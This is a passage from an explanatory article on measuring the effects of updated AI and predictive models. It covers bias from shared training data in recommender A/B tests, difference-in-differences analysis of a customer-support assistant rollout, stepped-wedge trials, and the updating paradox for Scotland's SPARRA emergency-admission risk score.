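Y_i = β_v(i) + δ_v(i)·M + Σ_j w_ij·γ_v(i)v(j).

Here β is the version's basic performance, M is the number of items it can recommend, and δ is its gain from each extra item. The weight w_ij is large if user j's behavior tells us a lot about user i's tastes. The last term, γ, depends on both users' versions. For example, γ_AB is how much a user on A benefits from the data of a user on B.

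Let W be the average total weight of other users' data. A half-and-half test then misses the total effect by about

(W/2)(γ_AA − γ_AB + γ_BA − γ_BB).

In the video example, only B's data help, and they help both versions equally. So γ_AA and γ_BA are zero, Wγ_AB and Wγ_BB are both 20, and the error is −20. More generally, if each version's data help both versions equally, the test is biased toward the version whose data are less useful.

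Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items, which became available gradually over 100 rounds. They compared pairs of recommendation methods, including random suggestions, perfect knowledge of users' tastes, and two methods that learn from past choices. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated how often people accepted a method's recommendations by a factor of nearly ten. The bias was often uneven, with one method benefiting much more from the other's data than the other did from its data.

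Their live evidence comes from a large recommendation system that boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. In the countries without the boost, engagement with recent content was higher where people's viewing overlapped more with viewing in the boosted countries. In the boosted countries, overlap made almost no difference. One would expect this pattern if training data leaked from the boosted countries to the rest. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after analysis is not fully rigorous. Countries with similar tastes may also share news and fashions, which could raise interest in the same new videos even if no training data leaked. Even if data did leak, the correlation does not show how much the leak distorted the estimated effect of the boost.

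Zheng and Zhao describe A/B tests of a new thumbnail format that showed no clear effect, though later analyses found a benefit after launch. Some changes to ranking algorithms also did better after launch than in their tests. The thumbnail case may have little to do with shared training data, since creators also redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format. Zheng and Zhao expect the error to favor the incumbent in most cases, because it generates most of the data, but the direction depends on which version explores. A new version that never explores could look excellent in a small test because it trains on data from the incumbent's exploration.

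### Three ways to separate the groups

The remedy has to stop each version from training on data generated by the other versions but still let it train on data from its own users, because the test should count how well a version learns from its own users. Brennan and colleagues compare three designs.

- A cluster-randomized test puts people with similar tastes in the same cluster and gives each cluster one version. The versions still share data, but most of what is relevant to a user comes from people on the same version.
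- A data-diverted test assigns users individually and trains each version only on its own users' data.
- A user-corpus co-diverted test divides the items as well, so that people on B can see only B's items. This suits changes that favor some creators, who would otherwise compete with everyone else for the same viewers.

Applying their formulas to the video example gives these estimates:

| Design | Estimate (true effect +16) | Main cost |
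|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | −4 | Wrong version wins |
| Cluster-randomized | +12, if a fifth of the learning crosses clusters | Less precision |
| Data-diverted | +6 | Half the training data for each version |
| User-corpus co-diverted | +6, if a smaller catalog hurts both versions equally | Half the data and half the items |

All three get the sign right here, but none recovers the full effect. The two diverted designs underestimate it because B makes only half its usual discoveries. The shortfall is worse when the groups differ in size, since the version trained on the smaller group has less data to learn from. A site testing B on 10% of users can reduce this problem by comparing them with a separate 10% on A, with each version trained only on its own group's data.

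In the main simulation, co-diversion removed the most bias and clustering the least, but the order changed with the methods compared and with how neatly users' tastes fell into clusters. Clustering introduced no new bias in the opposite direction, but it makes estimates less precise. By Brennan and colleagues' rule of thumb, the standard error grows by a factor of √(N/C) when N users form C clusters, so a million users in 10,000 clusters would give an error ten times as large. That is close to a worst case, in which everyone in a cluster behaves alike.

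Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured how much dividing the catalog reduced viewing on a large video platform. Two groups, each with 10% of viewers, had the same recommendation policy. One group could see new and little-known content from 70% of creators, the other from only 10%. The group with the smaller catalog spent 12.3% less time viewing such content and completed 19.0% fewer stories. Declines across the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

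In a real test both groups would have equally small catalogs, so most of this loss would cancel out. But the test would then measure the new version's effect on a worse service than the one people use. Shen and colleagues estimate that keeping the loss of viewing time within 5% requires 47% of viewers and creators in each group, which leaves room for only one such test at a time.

### Weighted training

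Si's alternative keeps all the data but changes how much each record counts. Suppose a share p of users has version B.

1. Train a classifier to estimate G(x), the probability that a record with features x came from a user on B. The features describe the user and the recommended item.
2. When training B, give the record a weight of G(x)/p.
3. When training A, give the same record a weight of (1 − G(x))/(1 − p).
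4. Repeat as new data arrive.

With half the users on each version, a recommendation that both make equally often has G = 0.5 and a weight of 1 for both. If three-quarters of the records for long videos come from B, each has a weight of 1.5 for B and 0.5 for A. A record that only B would have produced has a weight of 2 for B and 0 for A, so A's training no longer benefits from it. If the classifier is accurate, each version trains on the mix of records it would have produced by itself. Si also proves that no other weights achieve this with less variability.

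Si tested the method on a simulated video site, with two versions that differed slightly in how much they favored videos people were likely to finish. Si ran 100 simulated tests, each with 1.28 million users. The figures below are for the share of recommended videos that were short.

| Training method | Average error of the estimate (points) | Spread between repeated tests (points) | False alarms when the versions are identical |
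|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | +1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted data | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Weighting almost removed the bias, with much less spread than separate training. The last column is more worrying, because a standard significance test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time. Two copies of the same system become different when they train on different data, and each copy's peculiarities affect everyone in its group. The usual formula treats users as independent, so it leaves out this shared variation. For the other two outcomes, watch time and completion rate, the false alarm rate with weighting was much lower, at 9% and 11%. Si calls for new methods of calculating the uncertainty. Until they exist, a team using weighted or separate training needs to find out how often tests on its own system report a difference between identical versions.

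There is little evidence from live traffic for this kind of remedy. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested a related but cruder method than weighting at an advertising company. It dropped the other version's records from the training data where the two versions disagreed too much about which ad to show or how much to bid. The benchmark was a version that had earlier served all the traffic, so the other version had not influenced its training data. Average cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the benchmark, 9.73 with pooled training data, 10.74 with separate data, and 20.02 and 24.94 with two variants of the filter. The filtered results were closer to the benchmark, but the comparison covered one advertiser for three days, and the benchmark's 95% interval ran from 13.33 to 32.16.

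### When the test still picks the better version

A company that only has to choose between two versions can tolerate some bias in the estimated difference between them if the estimate has the right sign. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, studied when the sign is right. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, balancing trying uncertain options against using the best one found so far. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option.

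They found that whether the test ranks the two algorithms correctly depends on why the worse one is worse. If it explores too much, the test still ranks them correctly, because its own users get the worse recommendations that needless exploration produces. If it explores too little, sharing data can hide this weakness and make it appear to be the better algorithm.

The clearest example is a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far. Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the algorithm tries each once. With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, the good option fails and the bad one succeeds. The algorithm then picks the bad option forever, because the good option's average is zero and the bad one's can never fall to zero. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of users, T. But if it shares data with an algorithm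 that explores, that algorithm will try the good option again, and the results will eventually lead the greedy algorithm to pick it too.

Li and colleagues prove that when the test groups share data, the greedy algorithm's expected regret stays below a constant, however long the test runs. A well-tuned exploring algorithm's regret grows like log T, with or without sharing. The exploring algorithm therefore performs far better on its own but worse in the A/B test. The proofs cover particular families of algorithms and options whose quality never changes, so the general rule is well supported but not guaranteed to hold for real recommendation systems.

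The video example follows the same rule. The test shows B scoring 4 points lower than A however much B's discoveries add, because both groups share them equally. If the discoveries added only 2 points with everyone on B, B would be 2 points worse than A, and the test would correctly favor A. The test picks the wrong version when the discoveries would add more than 4 points.

Li and colleagues also propose a warning sign for companies that expand a test in stages. If moving more users to the apparent winner lowers the average result across all users, the apparent winner may depend on data generated by the other version. In the example, raising A's share from 50% to 75% lowers the overall completion rate from 58% to 54%. However, the stages take place at different times, so other changes can distort the comparison. A seasonal dip could trigger a false warning, and earlier discoveries that remain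 in the training data could delay a real one.

### When this applies to language models

Two language models that stay frozen during a test cannot learn from each other's users, so their test avoids this problem. Models are still usually frozen, and *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes training on data prepared in advance as the prevailing approach. The new version may have learned from the old version's conversations before the test, but this does not matter because it will keep that knowledge after release.

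The fault becomes possible when two versions both keep updating on pooled user feedback. Some products already update often enough for this to happen during a test. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' responses and can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system on the shopping site Taobao that uses a language model to suggest searches and updates the model daily from clicks. In a ten-day A/B test, the daily updates increased the click-through rate. The control model in that test was not updated, so it could not have learned from users' responses to the other model.

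Shared memory could have the same effect without any retraining. If two versions of a coding agent save notes to one store, then once one version solves a problem, the other can reuse its solution. ChatGPT's memory of an individual user does not have this effect as long as each user stays on one version.

There seems to be no published measurement of symbiosis bias between language models, and the results for video and advertising systems are a poor guide to its size. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Hannah Li (2026) assumes that different users' conversations are independent when analyzing A/B tests of language models. She notes that responses shaped by other people's conversations would create further spillovers, but does not study them.

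A developer could directly measure how pooling feedback affects version A by training one copy on feedback from A's users only and another on the same amount of pooled feedback, then replaying the same requests through both. Any difference in their responses beyond ordinary training noise would come from whose feedback each copy learned from.

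## A customer-support assistant: staggered rollout

When everyone switches to a new version on the same day, as in the chatbot logs, analysts can do little more than compare behavior before and after the switch. In a staggered rollout, people switch on different dates, so analysts can also compare people who have the new version with those still waiting for it.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a staggered rollout of an AI assistant to human customer-support agents who answered technical questions by chat. The agents worked for a large company that sells business software to small American firms, and most were in the Philippines. The assistant ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that the assistant's developer had trained further on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. It suggested replies and linked to internal documents.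 Only the agents saw its output, and they could use, edit or ignore it.

The rollout took place mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Agents first had to attend a three-hour online training session, and places were scarce because only two people taught it. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so that enough people were available to answer chats. In October 2020, about 5% of the average team had the assistant, and by January 2021 about 70% did. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents. Only 1,636 of these agents had the assistant at any point in the data, partly because the company had paid for a limited number of licenses.

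The main outcome was the number of customer problems an agent resolved per hour. Agents with the assistant averaged 2.5. Those who later got it averaged 2.0 beforehand, and those who never got it averaged 1.7. Agents with the assistant therefore resolved 0.8 more per hour than those who never got it, but some of that gap existed before anyone had the assistant. The before-and-after difference of 0.5 may also partly reflect practice, since new agents without the assistant improved from about 1.8 resolutions per hour to 2.5 over their first eight to ten months.

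### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. It takes the change among people who switched and subtracts the change among people who did not over the same period:

effect = (switchers after − switchers before) − (others after − others before).

Suppose agents who get the assistant go from 2.0 to 2.5 resolutions per hour, while those still waiting go from 1.7 to 1.9. The estimated effect is the difference between the two gains, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 resolutions per hour, so the groups' different starting levels don't matter.

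The comparison assumes that agents who have the assistant and agents who do not yet have it would have changed by the same amount without it. This parallel-trends assumption would fail if managers gave the assistant first to agents who were improving quickly. Analysts can check whether the groups moved together before either received the assistant, but they cannot observe how the agents who received it would have done without it. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) therefore calls the assumption fundamentally untestable. The paper also allows a weaker version, in which trends need to be parallel only among people with similar characteristics. For support agents, one such characteristic is time on the job, because beginners improve faster than veterans whatever tools they have.

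With many people and months, economists usually estimate everything at once with a regression:

y_it = α_i + δ_t + βA_it + γX_it + e_it.

Here y_it is agent i's result in month t, α_i is that agent's usual level, and δ_t is the effect of month t common to all agents. A_it is 1 if the agent has the assistant and 0 otherwise, X_it is the agent's months on the job, e_it is noise, and β is the assistant's effect on the result.

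Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated β at 0.30 resolutions per hour, a gain of 15%. Chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and customer satisfaction barely changed.

The gains varied widely between agents. Those with less than a month on the job resolved about 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year had no measurable gain. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth handled slightly more chats per hour but solved a slightly smaller share of problems, so they did not solve measurably more per hour. Their customers' satisfaction also fell slightly. The assistant was trained largely on the work of agents like them, so its suggestions contained little they didn't already know, and its ready-made replies may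 have led them to put in less thought.

Two further checks tested whether the gain came from how managers chose who went first. The first replaced each agent's own start date with the date their team first got access, which managers could less easily tailor to individuals. The estimate rose to 0.55. The second used a randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. The researchers did not know who had been in its control group, so they compared the 22 agents who got the assistant with all those who had not, and found a gain of 0.20. All three estimates, including the original, are positive, so favoritism probably did not create the gain, but its size remains rather uncertain.

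### Working without the assistant during outages

The assistant sometimes crashed for a few minutes to a few hours, which gave the researchers a rough way to measure what agents had learned. During an outage, agents worked without the assistant, so any remaining difference should come from the agents themselves. Google's tests of ad blindness used the same reasoning when they put both groups back on the same version.

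During outages, when the assistant showed no suggestions, agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they got it. After three months, they were faster. The gains came from agents who had followed its suggestions closely in their first month, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement. This fits the idea that agents learned by trying the suggested replies and seeing how customers reacted, though agents who choose to follow suggestions may also be quicker learners.

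The size of the effect is much less certain. Compared with before adoption, chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages but only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working. The assistant is very unlikely to have made chats longer, so chats during outages were probably different. The study's appendix also shows that chats in the outage analysis had already shortened by about two minutes over the ten months before agents got the assistant, so some of the later gain may be a continuation of that trend. The outages are decent evidence that agents could still work without the assistant, but a poor measure of how much skill they had gained.

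An assistant can also affect parts of a conversation where it isn't used. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, in which agents used an assistant mainly to diagnose problems and propose solutions. The assistant also made them faster and more active later in the chat. Customers uploaded fewer pictures, probably because agents needed less evidence. If a company keeps these chats to test its next model, its current model will have influenced the test data.

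### How the standard regression fails when effects grow

The regression assumes the assistant's effect is the same in every month. If the effect grows as people learn, the regression can produce badly wrong estimates. In this example, nothing would have changed without the assistant, so every number above zero is an effect of it.

| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, which switches in period 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
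| Group B, which switches in period 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Comparing A with B from period 0 to period 1 gives the correct effect. A rises by 1 and B stays the same, so the estimate is 1.

The regression also uses A as the control group for B from period 1 to period 2, because A's version does not change between those periods. B rises by 1, but A also rises by 1 because its users are still learning. Subtracting A's rise from B's gives an estimate of (1 − 0) − (2 − 1) = 0, although the true effect on B is 1.

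In this case the regression averages the two comparisons and gives 0.5, which is lower than every effect in the table. The average of those effects is 1.33. If A's outcome in period 2 were 4 instead of 2, the second comparison would give 1 − 3 = −2 and the regression would give −0.5, so the tool would appear to do harm even though it helped everyone in every period.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, survey the research on this problem. They take the name "forbidden comparisons" from the economists Borusyak and Jaravel, and write the regression's expected result for two such groups as

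½E_B2 + E_A1 − ½E_A2,

where E_A2, for example, is the effect on group A in period 2. The minus sign means that the better the tool eventually works for early users, the worse it looks. They found that 26 of 100 highly cited papers in the *American Economic Review*, published from 2015 to 2019, had used regressions of this general type. Many of those results may still be right, since the bias disappears if effects are constant and can be small if most of the comparison group never switches.

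The effects of AI tools are quite likely to grow over time. The support agents followed 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average, and the third of agents who initially followed the fewest increased their rate by more than half within five months.

### Comparing only with people who have not switched

The repair is to leave out the forbidden comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each group g, defined by when it switched, in each later period t:

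effect(g, t) = (change in group g from g − 1 to t) − (change over the same time in people who have not switched by t).

In the table, both groups have switched by period 2, so there is no comparison group left. Suppose a third group, C, never switches and stays at 0. Comparing A and B with C gives the correct effects, which are 1 for A in period 1, 2 for A in period 2, and 1 for B in period 2. Analysts can average these in whatever way suits the decision. Averaging by time since the switch gives 1 in the first period of use and 2 in the second, which shows the learning that the standard regression had turned into bias.

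*Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Sun and Abraham, 2018) reaches much the same result with a modified regression. The regression estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period since its switch, then averages these effects across groups, weighted by group size. It compares adopters with people who never switch or, if everyone eventually does, with the last to switch. Sun and Abraham also show that an ordinary regression on time since the switch can mix up effects from different periods, so it may show diverging trends before a release when there were none, or hide real ones.

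The estimated gain for the support agents depends on the method. According to the study's appendix, the standard regression gives 0.30 resolutions per hour, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method 0.49, and Sun and Abraham's 0.52. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as similar, and all of them favor the assistant, but a gain of 0.49 is about 25% of the earlier average, well above the headline 15%. Another method, by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, gives 0.22, perhaps because its basic form measures only the effect at the time of the switch. Growing effects may not explain the whole gap. By Sun and Abraham's method, the gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady, so the standard regression had little growth to subtract. The methods also weight agents and months differently.

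### Randomizing the order

A stepped-wedge trial makes the parallel-trends assumption more credible by randomizing the order in which clusters switch, instead of letting managers choose it. The clusters, here support teams, all start on the old version. At regular intervals some of them switch, in random order, until every team has the new one. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, point out that randomization rules out systematically biased allocation, such as a manager switching the strongest teams first.

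Calendar time still affects the comparison in a staggered rollout, because the old version's data come mostly from early months and the new version's from late ones. Suppose three teams switch in months 2, 3 and 4 of a four-month trial. The new version has no effect, but every team's success rate rises by 2 points a month as customers get used to a redesigned website. The old version's data come from month 1.67 on average and the new version's from month 3.33, so a simple comparison makes the new version look 3.3 points better.

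To prevent this, the statistical model needs a term for each calendar month, like δ_t in the regression above. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2016), in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design*, cite a review in which 67% of published stepped-wedge trials had not adjusted for time trends. They recommend adjusting even when the trend is not statistically significant.

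Randomization does not solve the problem of growing effects either. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, show that with random switching dates the standard estimate is unbiased for a particular weighted average of effects. Unfortunately, it may not be an average that anyone wants. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, derived the weights for a common model that assumes the full effect arrives at once. Let E(s) be the true effect in the s-th period of use. The model's expected estimate is

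w₁E(1) + w₂E(2) + w₃E(3) + …,

where the weights add up to 1 but the last one is always negative if clusters differ in their usual level. Their formula also depends on how much of the variation in clusters' average results comes from lasting differences between clusters. If the share is half and there are six switching dates, the weights are about 0.69, 0.37, 0.14, −0.02, −0.09 and −0.09. Suppose a new version makes no difference for three months, while people learn to use it, and then raises the success rate by 1 point. Its average effect over six months is half a point, but the expected estimate is about −0.2.

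The remedy resembles the one in economics. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that estimate a separate effect for each length of use. Analysts can then report the average of these effects or the effect at one chosen length of use.

They also need to decide what makes the effect vary. With a chatbot, it might depend on how long a person has used the new version, or on the date, because the developer updates the chatbot for everyone at once. Lee (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, found that a statistical model built for one of these patterns can give an average effect with the wrong sign when the other is true. If the effect varies only by date, a simple model that assumes a constant effect is relatively safe. Both patterns could easily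 occur together in a software rollout, so a company should at least record when it updated the chatbot during the trial.

### Raising the share of users on a new version

Online companies often release a new version in a ramp-up, first to a small random share of users, then to more, and finally to everyone. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe the trade-off at LinkedIn, where some teams wasted time by ramping too slowly and others made poor decisions by ramping too fast.

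A ramp-up can also reveal interference, which occurs when one person's version affects other people. Without interference, the gap between the versions should be about the same when 10% of users have the new one as when 50% do. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a LinkedIn marketplace test in which the gap shrank as more users got the new version. Competition in the marketplace could explain the pattern.

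To see how, suppose 100 sellers share 100 sales a day, and a new AI tool makes a seller twice as attractive to buyers.

| Share of sellers with the tool | Daily sales with it | Daily sales without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.00 | – | – |

Each seller made one sale a day before the release and makes one a day once every seller has the tool. The total effect is zero, but a test on 10% of sellers suggests that the tool doubles sales. The average over all sellers, which Li and colleagues recommend watching in tests with shared training data, would also help here. It stays at 1.00 at every stage, so the tool has only moved sales between sellers.

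The gap can change for reasons other than interference. A later stage may fall in a busy season, when the new version helps more, or the first users may have become better at using it. Han and colleagues offer a test that avoids much of this difficulty. The analyst calculates how results changed between two stages for people whose own version stayed the same, then checks whether the changes were larger for those with more friends or competitors on the new version. Shuffling the other users' version histories many times shows how strong that link would be by chance. The analyst has to guess who might affect whom, but a wrong guess makes the test less likely to detect interference without creating false alarms.

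In a support center, interference could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Agents without the assistant might copy good replies from colleagues who have it. The comparison group would then improve too, and the gap between the groups would understate the assistant's benefit.

### Pooling days with different shares

Ramp-ups also make it easy to reverse a result by accident. Suppose a support center handles 1,000 chats in a quiet week and another 1,000 in the week of a tax deadline, when customers' problems are harder. It raises version 2's share of chats from 10% in the first week to 90% in the second.

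| Problems solved | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet week | 810 of 900 (90%) | 92 of 100 (92%) |
| Deadline week | 70 of 100 (70%) | 666 of 900 (74%) |
| Both weeks together | 880 of 1,000 (88.0%) | 758 of 1,000 (75.8%) |

Version 2 did better in both weeks, by 2 points and then by 4. In the pooled figures it is 12.2 points worse, because most of its chats came from the harder week. The same reversal occurred with the kidney-stone treatments, but in this case the company created the imbalance by changing the shares. It can be corrected by comparing the versions within each week and then averaging the differences, which gives each week the same weight for both versions. With the two weeks weighted equally, version 2 is 3 points better.

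*Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a real digital marketing case in which an algorithm tested two messages and sent more traffic to whichever seemed to be winning. During the second week, it moved traffic toward message A. The pooled averages favored A, although B had the higher average on most days. The algorithm acted on these misleading averages, so its choices made the error worse.

### Replacing version 1 with version 2

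The support study mainly compares having an assistant with having none. In a comparison of two versions, people already have version 1, so the comparison group should be people who still use it.

Using people with no assistant as a second comparison group can introduce the same error as before. Suppose users of version 1 are still learning and gain 0.05 resolutions per hour each month. Over two months, comparing people who move to version 2 with people who have no assistant would count 0.1 resolutions per hour of that learning as a benefit of version 2. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) stresses the need to control for the treatment each group had at the start. People who switch therefore need a comparison group with similar experience of version 1.

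Agents also carry over habits from version 1. If they have learned to ignore its suggestions on tax questions, they may at first ignore better ones from version 2, and early results will then understate how much version 2 can help them. If they have already learned from version 1 the best ways to calm a customer, version 2 may help them less than it would help new employees. This difference matters in support centers because, by industry estimates, about 60% of agents leave each year. A company should report the effect on existing users separately from the effect on people who start with each version.

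Brynjolfsson and colleagues could make only a limited comparison between versions, because the assistant's maker sent each model update to all its users and nobody stayed on the old version. They instead compared early, middle and late adopters, who had started with different versions, and found similar gains in the first month of use. This suggests that the updates made no large difference to beginners, but late adopters could also learn from colleagues who already knew the tool, which might have hidden a decline in the model.

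Finally, the comparison ends when the company withdraws version 1. Suppose three teams switch from version 1 to version 2 in months 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Version 2 adds 0.1 resolutions per hour in a team's first month of use, 0.2 in the second and 0.3 in the third. In month 1, comparing the first team with the other two gives 0.1. In month 2, only the third team is still on version 1, and comparisons with it give 0.2 for the first team and 0.1 for the second. In month 3, no team is still on version 1, so the company can't separate the first team's gain of 0.3 from the effects of anything else that happened that month. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) makes the general point that once everyone has switched, there are no data for estimating the effect of the period itself. If people need three months to learn the new version, the company has to keep a randomly chosen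 team on version 1 for at least that long.

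## Scotland's emergency-admission score: updating a model whose predictions are acted on

The customer-support assistant changed how agents worked, but the company could still count the problems they solved. A model that predicts harm is harder to judge, because people may prevent the harm it predicts. Scotland's health service has this problem with SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), a score that estimates a patient's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year.

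SPARRA dates from 2006, and version 3 has been in use since 2012. Public Health Scotland calculates the score every month for about 80% of the population (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024, *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*). Scores run from 1 to 99 and give the estimated percentage chance of emergency admission. General practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores and offer extra care to those at high risk. At one time they had an incentive to review patients with scores of 40 to 60.

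Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) describe version 4, the intended replacement for version 3, in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. Version 3 consists of four regressions for different groups of patients, such as the frail elderly, and its coefficients have not changed since 2012. Version 4 combines several machine-learning methods and also uses groups of diagnoses and prescriptions that tend to occur together. The team built it on records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. It predicts whether someone will have an emergency admission or die within a year, which happened in 9% of cases.

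### The gains from version 4

Discrimination is how well a score ranks people by risk. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC rose from 0.781 in version 3 to 0.799 in version 4. AUPRC, which gives more weight to how many of the patients flagged as high-risk have the event, rose from 0.357 to 0.389.

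Calibration is how well the predicted chances match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a score of 20 will have the event. Version 4 was better calibrated, especially where the observed risk was near 50%, and also among patients whose two scores differed by more than 10 points.

These apparently small gains matter when a health service can help only a limited number of people. About 4,000 more people were later admitted among the 50,000 with the highest version 4 scores than among the 50,000 with the highest version 3 scores.

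Both versions scored the same patients on the same dates, so this is a fixed-input comparison. Version 4 had a slight advantage because the test also counted deaths and version 3 predicts only admissions, but deaths without an earlier admission made up only 5% of the events.

The more serious problem is with the labels. GPs could see version 3 scores throughout the period, and the study left out anyone who had no such score. If a GP acted on a high score and prevented an admission, the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Version 4 learned from those records that such patients were at fairly low risk, and predicting low risk for them then improved its test results.

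Nobody knows how much of the gain arose this way, because there are no records of Scottish general practice in those years without version 3. The share may be modest. To estimate version 4's benefits, Liley and colleagues assumed that 20% of emergency admissions are avoidable, in which case even perfect use of the scores would typically lower a 40% risk only to 32%. A simple regression fitted to the same recent records reached an AUROC of only 0.788, so more than half of the gain came from the more flexible methods. This is weaker evidence that the share is modest, because a flexible method can also learn more exactly how GPs respond.

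### The updating paradox

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, by Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), gives the general theory. They call an update naive if developers fit a new model to the latest records and replace the old model with it, ignoring what people did in response to the old model.

Suppose patients of a certain kind have a 40% risk of admission if untreated and 15% if treated. Their doctor treats anyone with a score above 30%.

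| Model in use | Score | Doctor's response | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Acts | 15% |
| Second, fitted to outcomes under the first | 15% | Stops acting | 40% |
| Third, fitted to outcomes under the second | 40% | Acts | 15% |

On records collected while the first model was in use, the second model is perfectly calibrated, while the first model's predictions are 25 percentage points too high because patients stayed out of hospital. A team that compared the models on those records would choose the second, and admissions would rise from 15% to 40%. With more patients admitted, the second model's predictions would then be 25 points too low.

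### What repeated updates lead to

In the formal setting of the 2021 paper, an epoch e is the period in which one model is in use. Each epoch has two moments. At t = 0 the doctor receives the score, and at t = 1 the outcome occurs, after any treatment. A patient has fixed features xˢ, such as age, and features xᵃ that a doctor can change, such as current medication. There are also latent features xˡ, such as blood pressure, which affect the risk but are missing from the model's data. The function f gives the risk after treatment, and gᵃ and gˡ describe how doctors change the features in response to a score. If ρₑ is the score fitted in epoch e, then

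ρₑ = E[f(xˢ, gᵃ(ρₑ₋₁, xᵃ), gˡ(ρₑ₋₁, Xˡ))] = h(ρₑ₋₁),

where the average is over the latent features. Each new score is therefore a function h of the previous one.

Liley and colleagues assume ideal conditions for updating. Each epoch brings new patients from the same population, doctors always respond in the same way, and the developers estimate every risk exactly. Any failure must therefore come from the updating itself.

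Higher scores lead to more treatment, which lowers risk, so h slopes downward. There is then exactly one score z for which h(z) = z. At that score, the prediction matches the risk that results from acting on it. The paper proves that how the score changes over later updates depends on how steep h is.

- If the slope at z is −1 or steeper, the scores never settle at z unless they start there. They end up alternating between two values.
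- If the doctors' responses and their effects on risk are gradual enough to keep the slope shallower than −1, the scores converge to z.

A doctor's strict threshold is an extreme case of a steep response. Suppose the doctor instead adjusts the treatment to the score, so that each percentage point of score lowers the risk by 0.625 percentage points. Then h(ρ) = 40% − 0.625ρ. The first two scores are again 40% and 15%, but the next three are 30.6%, 20.9% and 27.0%, and the scores eventually settle at 24.6%.

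That final score is accurate, but the patient would be better off with a score of 40%, which prompts treatment that would bring the risk down to 15%. A stable score can also waste treatment. In one of the paper's examples, with two equally common kinds of patient, the stable score leads to an adverse event in 42.8% of cases. Spending the same amount on only the higher-risk patients lowers this to 42.3%.

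The paper also gives an example in which a better method looks worse after an update. A crude first model gives every patient one of two scores, and its average error is 0.124. A logistic regression, which gives a smooth range of scores, would have an error of 0.056 on the same untreated population. But the developers fit it after doctors have begun acting on the crude scores. Treatment now changes abruptly at the boundary between the two scores, so a smooth curve fits the resulting risks badly, and the measured error is 0.197. A before-and-after comparison would show the error rising by more than half, and the developers might return to the worse method. Liley and colleagues recommend fitting both methods to the same epoch's data before attributing the higher error to the new method.

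*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) adds a related result for models that developers retrain repeatedly on data affected by earlier predictions. The first model in the series has the tightest upper bound on its excess error. This result compares guarantees, so a later model may still do better in practice.

### Showing doctors the higher score

Version 4 estimates the risk that remains after GPs have responded to version 3. The SPARRA team therefore proposed keeping version 3 in use. Ideally, a GP would act on the version 3 score, then act again on the version 4 score. Since that is impractical, Liley and colleagues suggested giving GPs the higher of the two scores.

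In the example, the doctor would see 40%, the higher of the two scores, instead of 15%, and would go on treating the patient. Using the higher score slightly worsens discrimination and calibration, at least on the existing records. This is a sensible precaution for one update, but it guards only against scores that are too low. If version 3 overestimates someone's risk for reasons unrelated to treatment, the GP will still see the overestimate. A version 5 would have the same problem, and keeping the highest of three scores would preserve even more old errors.

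### A holdout group without scores

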